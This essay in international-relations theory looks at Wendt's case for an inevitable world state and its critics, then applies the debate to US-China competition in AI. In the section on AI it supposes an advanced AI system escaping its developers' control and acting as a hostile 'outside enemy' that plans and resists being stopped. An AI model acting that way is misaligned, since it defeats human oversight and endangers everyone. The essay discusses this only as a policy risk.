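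Deudney thinks such an authority has become more likely, but he doesn't call it inevitable. In his theory, new weapons come mostly from unpredictable scientific discoveries, and people don't always build the institutions that would make them safer. In his 2016 interview, he added that states have often formed to resist an outside enemy, and that humanity doesn't have one. Shared dangers are mostly side effects of what everyone does, such as climate change, and these do little to unite people under a single government.

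Deudney expects either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy, though he favours an exit through the mutual restraints described earlier rather than through a world state. For example, an international agency might hold part of the launch codes for every country's nuclear weapons and release them only under agreed conditions. Deudney also borrowed an idea from the writer Jonathan Schell. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?* (Pavković, 2015) explains that, under this idea, governments would abolish their nuclear weapons but keep the means to rebuild them within an agreed time, under inspection. If one state broke the agreement, the others would rearm, so it would gain little by cheating.

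The same method could support a pause in AI development. The United States and China might stop training larger models but keep their chips and engineers ready, so that either could resume within weeks if the other cheated. This would keep an honest country from falling behind because it had dismantled its industry. But it would work only if a head start of a few weeks did not decide the contest, and the people who most want a pause tend to fear that such a lead might be decisive.

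### Kavka's objections

Deudney's theory resembles Hobbes's argument for obeying a government. Hobbes thought that even a weak person can kill a strong one, so nobody is safe without a common power, and everyone does better to obey one. If nuclear weapons make states as easy to destroy as people are to kill, states should reason the same way.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka found two problems in 1987 with comparing states to individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. A murderer might expect to survive the crime, but a government that attacks a nuclear power can expect to be destroyed in return. Deterrence therefore makes anarchy more bearable for states than Hobbes thought it was for individuals. During the Cold War, both superpowers preferred a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

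Kavka also noticed that Hobbes was telling people to obey a state that already existed, which is much easier than creating one. A citizen can safely give up a weapon when the police will disarm the neighbours too, but before there are any police, whoever disarms first is defenceless against everyone else. Suppose the United States and China agreed to hand all their nuclear weapons to a joint command. Each would be tempted to hide 50 of them and would expect the other to do the same. Even if both complied, the officers of the joint command would then have the weapons, and nobody above them could stop them from using the weapons on one another.

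Wendt accepts both objections. He concludes that a government that weighs only its gains and losses might stay in a dangerous anarchy forever, so the material argument cannot prove that a world state is inevitable. A world state would be inevitable only if something also changed what states want.

### The struggle for recognition

Wendt finds the missing cause in Hegel, who thought that people want recognition from others as well as survival. Wendt uses "recognition" to mean that others accept a person or group as having rights that nobody may violate without giving reasons. A slave lacks it, and so does an enemy whom soldiers may kill on sight. People will sometimes die for it, and Wendt doubts that the wish for safety alone can explain revolutions or soldiers' willingness to fight.

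Anyone might prefer to receive recognition without giving it, but people who are denied it resist, and holding them down takes a lot of resources. Hegel added that a master gets little satisfaction from the respect of a slave whose opinion he considers worthless. Wendt therefore expects unequal arrangements to break down in the long run, though some have lasted for centuries.

Recognition also makes it easier for a state to disarm first. When people recognise others as equals, they begin to include them in "we", as Bavarians and Prussians came to think of themselves as Germans. States that have changed in this way no longer treat every agreement as a bargain with a possible enemy.

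Wendt also gives a reason for weapons to keep getting more destructive. A state that fears its neighbours has an incentive to invent a weapon they lack, and they copy it if it works. This arms race makes war more harmful even if no government wants deadlier weapons for their own sake.

### Five stages

Wendt's argument has five stages. In each of the first four, people or states lack some part of the recognition they want, and increasingly destructive war makes this harder to tolerate.

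The first stage is a system of states, in which every state treats the others as enemies without rights. A much stronger state conquers its neighbours. If conquest continues until one state remains, its rule lasts only if it recognises the people it has conquered, because otherwise they will try to break away. If two states are equally strong, they wear each other out until each accepts the other's right to exist. Wendt sees the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, as roughly this kind of settlement.

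In a society of states, the second stage, rivals recognise one another's sovereignty but may still fight limited wars over territory or other gains. These wars become more destructive as weapons improve, and citizens have less reason to die in them because their country would survive a defeat. Wendt expects citizens to make their leaders more cautious until states stop fighting altogether. This stage best describes the United States and China. Each accepts the other's right to exist, but both prepare for a war over Taiwan.

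States in the third stage, world society, settle all their disputes peacefully. But no state has a duty to help the others if a revolution produces an aggressive government. Suppose A and B live in peace and C threatens B. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile state on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B even though C has not threatened A. Wendt thinks states that form such alliances are more likely to survive, so the practice spreads.

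This leads to the fourth stage, universal collective security, in which every state defends every other. The system is still voluntary, so a member can leave and rearm. Each state also keeps the right to decide that foreigners are enemies and kill them. Wendt admits that moving from here to the fifth stage, a world state, is the hardest step in his argument. He expects memories of earlier wars to discourage states from going backwards. States that already defended one another would also find it awkward to explain why they wanted to keep the right to stop. Above all, he thinks that recognition is incomplete while it depends on another country's goodwill.

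That last claim is doubtful as a prediction. Canada and the United States lived in peace for generations without a common government, and few people in either country felt the lack of one. In late 2024, President-elect Donald Trump began saying that Canada should become the 51st American state, which showed how far Canada's security had depended on American goodwill. Canadians responded by boycotting American goods and looking for other trading partners, not by asking for an authority above both countries. The insecurity that Wendt describes was real, but it made Canadians more attached to their sovereignty.

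Wendt came to think the last step needed more support. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) added the moral argument that power should be accountable to the people it affects. Iraqis, for example, had no say in the American decision to invade their country. If democrats accept this principle, they should want a higher authority over the use of force. Wendt assumed that liberal democracy would first spread everywhere. Even if he is right about democracies, the argument gives China's present government little reason to agree.

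### Why the great powers would join

The argument is weakest for the great powers, which Wendt calls "arguably the greatest hurdle". Small countries have little to lose from a world state, because stronger ones can already coerce them. A great power enjoys most of the benefits of recognition without having to recognize others in return. It can treat other states largely as it likes and protect its wealth with immigration controls. Wendt asks what it could gain by joining a world state.

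He answers that a great power's privileges will not last. Individuals and small states will go on demanding recognition, and the spread of destructive weapons will make them harder to ignore. His examples in 2003 were North Korea and al-Qaeda. Smaller states can also merge into new great powers that balance the old ones, perhaps starting new arms races. Acting alone will come to look less legitimate. A rational great power should then prefer a world in which others have no reason to threaten it.

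The record since 2003 gives this reply only limited support. North Korea did acquire nuclear weapons, which made the country much harder for the United States to threaten. But the weapons made its sovereignty more secure, and neither government moved towards a common authority. After al-Qaeda's attacks in 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan and greatly expanded its surveillance. A great power can respond to a new threat by attacking its source or watching more people, and either is easier than giving up the right to use force.

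Rivals can also cooperate to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Wendt conceded in a note that his argument had limited force while few states had nuclear missiles, but he considered their spread inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union instead used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit it, which shows that rival great powers may cooperate closely to preserve their privileges.

New coalitions of smaller states would not necessarily help either. The European Union is the obvious example, yet its members still control their own armies. If they merged them, the new European power would have its own privileges to protect. In AI, a coalition of middle powers would also need chips and data centres that the United States could not cut off.

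Wendt's reply also assumes that a great power can choose to live in a less threatening world. The United States cannot choose this without China. If both would be safer under a common authority but neither can safely submit first, Kavka's problem remains. Wendt expects a shared identity to solve it, but in his theory that identity develops in the third and fourth stages, which the two powers have not reached.

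Their rivalry is also partly over esteem, which a world state could not provide. Wendt distinguishes esteem, such as being admired as clever or important, from legal recognition, which a court can enforce. China already has legal recognition as a state and a permanent seat on the Security Council. Leadership in AI would bring prestige as well as power, and no constitution can give that leadership to both countries at once.

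### What the critics say

One objection to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable is that nothing people do in politics is inevitable. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, pointed out that Wendt helped found constructivism, the school that explains world politics by the ideas people hold and can change. Shannon argued that Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it, and that his talk of inevitability distracts from the conditions that might make a world state possible.

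Wendt had tried to answer this in the 2003 paper by arguing that people choose how a world state comes about and how quickly, just as many different decisions can lead to the same result in a market. Those who believe in a world state may bring it closer, but they may also use the belief to justify a war against anyone who resists, as earlier believers in historical destiny did. This answer shows how human choices can affect the process, but not why they could never prevent the outcome. Shannon's advice to study the conditions is more useful for AI policy because officials can act on them.

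Another objection is that a world state would be a tyranny. In *What's Wrong With a World State*, Burns (2015) revived Kant's warning that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". Burns thinks people govern themselves well only where they share traditions and loyalties, and that better communications would help distant bureaucrats take self-government away. Wendt replies that large democracies already have this problem and manage it by electing representatives and leaving many decisions to local governments. He adds that today's system is despotic towards foreigners, since a powerful state can kill them without answering to them.

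Wendt also argues that a world despotism would not last, because people denied recognition would rebel. AI makes this less convincing. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and informers, who might refuse an order or change sides. If machines could watch the population and suppress a revolt, a ruler would need far fewer willing people. Wendt's process could then end in a stable tyranny, although this would not meet his definition of a world state.

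Even a well-run world state might have members that want to leave. Pavković discusses the political theorist Luis Cabrera's warning that a world authority created quickly to prevent nuclear war could bring lasting secessionist conflict to people who had been fairly safe. Wendt would treat secession as a crime, but Pavković answers that this would not deter people who believe they are defending themselves. In his example, citizens who may all have begun with a strong sense of belonging to one world disagree deeply about matters such as keeping dying people alive on machines. The dispute disrupts tax collection, the world state sends forces against one side, and that side fights back and secedes.

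Other proposals avoid this war but offer less protection. The economist James Yunker would let members leave peacefully and keep their own nuclear weapons. His federation would not have to fight a civil war over membership, but it could not remove the danger that led people to want a world state. The same choice would arise with AI. A member that could leave with its data centres intact could restart the race, but an authority that tried to stop it from leaving might have to attack a nuclear power.

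Wendt's theory is also hard to test, because he counts both mergers and break-ups of states as support for it. He cites an estimate that the world had about 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 states today. The number of states has risen since 1945 as empires broke up, but Wendt argues that this also fits his theory, because colonised peoples were struggling for recognition and can join a larger body freely only after they have it.

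In his 2015 talk, Wendt also cited the deepening of the European Union and the growing habit of asking the UN to authorise the use of force as signs of progress. Britain then left the Union in 2020, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without UN authorisation. These events do not refute Wendt, who allows for steps backwards and now guesses that a world state may take 100 or 200 years, but they show that his theory is little help to a government trying to predict the next decade. He also asked why states should stop merging before only one is left, and found it implausible that the last two would balance each other forever, though nuclear deterrence is a good reason to think they might.

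The most damaging problem is Wendt's definition of "inevitable". He excludes shocks from outside the system, such as an asteroid or a plague, that might destroy it before a world state formed. But he cannot exclude nuclear war in the same way, because it would come from the same competition that is supposed to produce the world state. As weapons improve, states have stronger reasons to form a common authority, but they also become more likely to destroy themselves first.

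### What AI adds

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, states cannot reliably solve their common problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting to destroy everything. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

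In one of his examples, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In another, a great power could destroy its rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation, so each side would be afraid to wait. Weapons that are easy to make call for policing strict enough to stop almost every attempt in advance, while dangerous incentives between states call for an authority that can restrain states. AI could create either danger, and the two would affect great-power rivalry very differently.

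#### A danger that spreads to small groups

Suppose AI lets a person with ordinary training design a virus that could kill millions, and each person with the means has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The chance that somebody uses it is then about 1 per cent a year if 10,000 people have the means, and about 63 per cent if a million do. These numbers are invented, but they show why wide access can be dangerous even if almost everyone is harmless.

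Deterrence gives little protection here, because some attackers are willing to die and others would expect to stay hidden. Kavka's claim that retaliation makes anarchy bearable therefore doesn't apply. AI also spreads far more easily than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, but anyone can copy an open model, and the best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

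Wendt's prediction about spreading weapons looks strongest in this case. Washington and Beijing would both be in danger, and neither could gain much from letting terrorists keep such weapons. But they could act without a world state, by each policing its own territory and together pressing other countries to accept something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Such policing could still be very intrusive. In Bostrom's extreme example, everyone would have to wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would monitor the feeds for signs of a forbidden experiment. A government could introduce something like this without giving up any sovereignty. People might then live under the surveillance that critics fear from a world state, even though two rival great powers remained.

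#### A danger that only great powers can create

Suppose the greatest danger comes from AI systems that only a few enormous projects can build, and that one of these systems might escape its developers' control. Far fewer people could cause the disaster, but they would work in the two countries that nobody else can coerce, so policing the rest of the world would not prevent it.

Deterrence is again a poor protection, this time because the disaster would be an accident, and fear of retaliation can only prevent deliberate acts such as missile launches. To this extent, AI makes a stronger case for a common authority than nuclear weapons do. But disarming first is as serious a problem as ever, because a country that stopped its project would depend on its rival's honesty. Each government may also believe that its own engineers are careful and that only the other side's are likely to lose control.

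The great powers most need an authority above them in their rivalry over advanced AI, but this is also where they have the most reason to refuse one. Shared danger does most to push rivals toward a world state when both sides see the danger in the same way. The dangers of AI are more disputed than those of nuclear weapons were, and a president who thinks the risk is small will not give up sovereignty to avoid it.

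The two dangers may also arrive one after the other. A new capability might need a giant data centre at first and run on rented computers a year later. During that year, the two governments could agree on safeguards before anyone else had the technology. But each would also have the most to gain from using its lead during that time.

#### An enemy from outside

An AI system that escaped control might supply the outside enemy that Deudney says humanity lacks. Like pollution, it would begin as a side effect of human activity, but it could also plan and resist attempts to stop it. In 1987, President Reagan told the UN General Assembly that the world's differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened it. A hostile AI is a more plausible version of that threat, and American and Chinese officials might cooperate against it within hours.

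Rival governments might fail to recognise a shared danger from an AI system. If a system shut down part of China's electricity supply, Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an American cyberattack. Even if both governments identified the system correctly, an alliance to fight it might not outlast the emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together in 1945 and were rivals again within two years. A lasting authority could emerge only if the danger continued and the allies kept believing in it.

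In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed creating the authority in advance, as a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other projects. The consortium would formally be a treaty organisation, well short of a world state. But if advanced AI became the most powerful military tool, being its sole owner would give the consortium something close to a monopoly on force. Waltz's worry about a struggle to capture the central authority would then apply in full.

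Lewis-Jones suggests that states may resist even when they understand the danger. He argues that nuclear weapons have become part of how the countries that own them see themselves, so disarming would threaten their identity as well as their defences. Officials in Washington who treat winning the AI race as proof of American greatness might be similarly reluctant to stop. Lewis-Jones recommends a common security arrangement among the great powers, but thinks it can succeed only if governments see humanity's survival as part of their national security. This condition is easier to meet than Wendt's shared identity, because a government can fear an accident that would kill its own citizens without caring about foreigners.

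### Catastrophe before government

Many people expect a disaster to unite rival states when argument cannot. Deudney used to think that the use of nuclear weapons would lead to a major reform of world order, or even a revolution. He is now less confident that "the deluge will lead to the covenant", and fears that using nuclear weapons could instead start a long period of further arms races and more nuclear use.

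The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki supports his doubt. It made world government a popular cause and helped produce the Baruch Plan, but within a few years both superpowers were building larger bombs. But after the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon went off, the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The crisis had badly frightened their leaders, and both governments could still negotiate.

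An AI accident would probably bring the rivals together only if it frightened both governments without destroying either and its cause was clear enough that neither blamed the other. Even then, a hotline or an agreed safety rule would be a much more likely result than a world state. An accident that harmed only one country might make the other try harder to win.

Rivals may also run out of time to form a world state. If rivalry carries a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe from which civilisation would not recover, the chance of avoiding one is about 37 per cent over 100 years and 13 per cent over 200. If the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, those chances are about 90 and 82 per cent. Nobody knows the true risk. In a war game about Taiwan that Lewis-Jones describes, three of the 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties, though this result doesn't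 show how likely such a war is to begin.

At the higher risk, a world state that took as long as Wendt expects would probably come too late. Modest agreements could lower the risk much sooner. If an incident channel and some safety rules cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through the first 100 years would rise from 37 to 61 per cent, even if the United States and China remained rivals.
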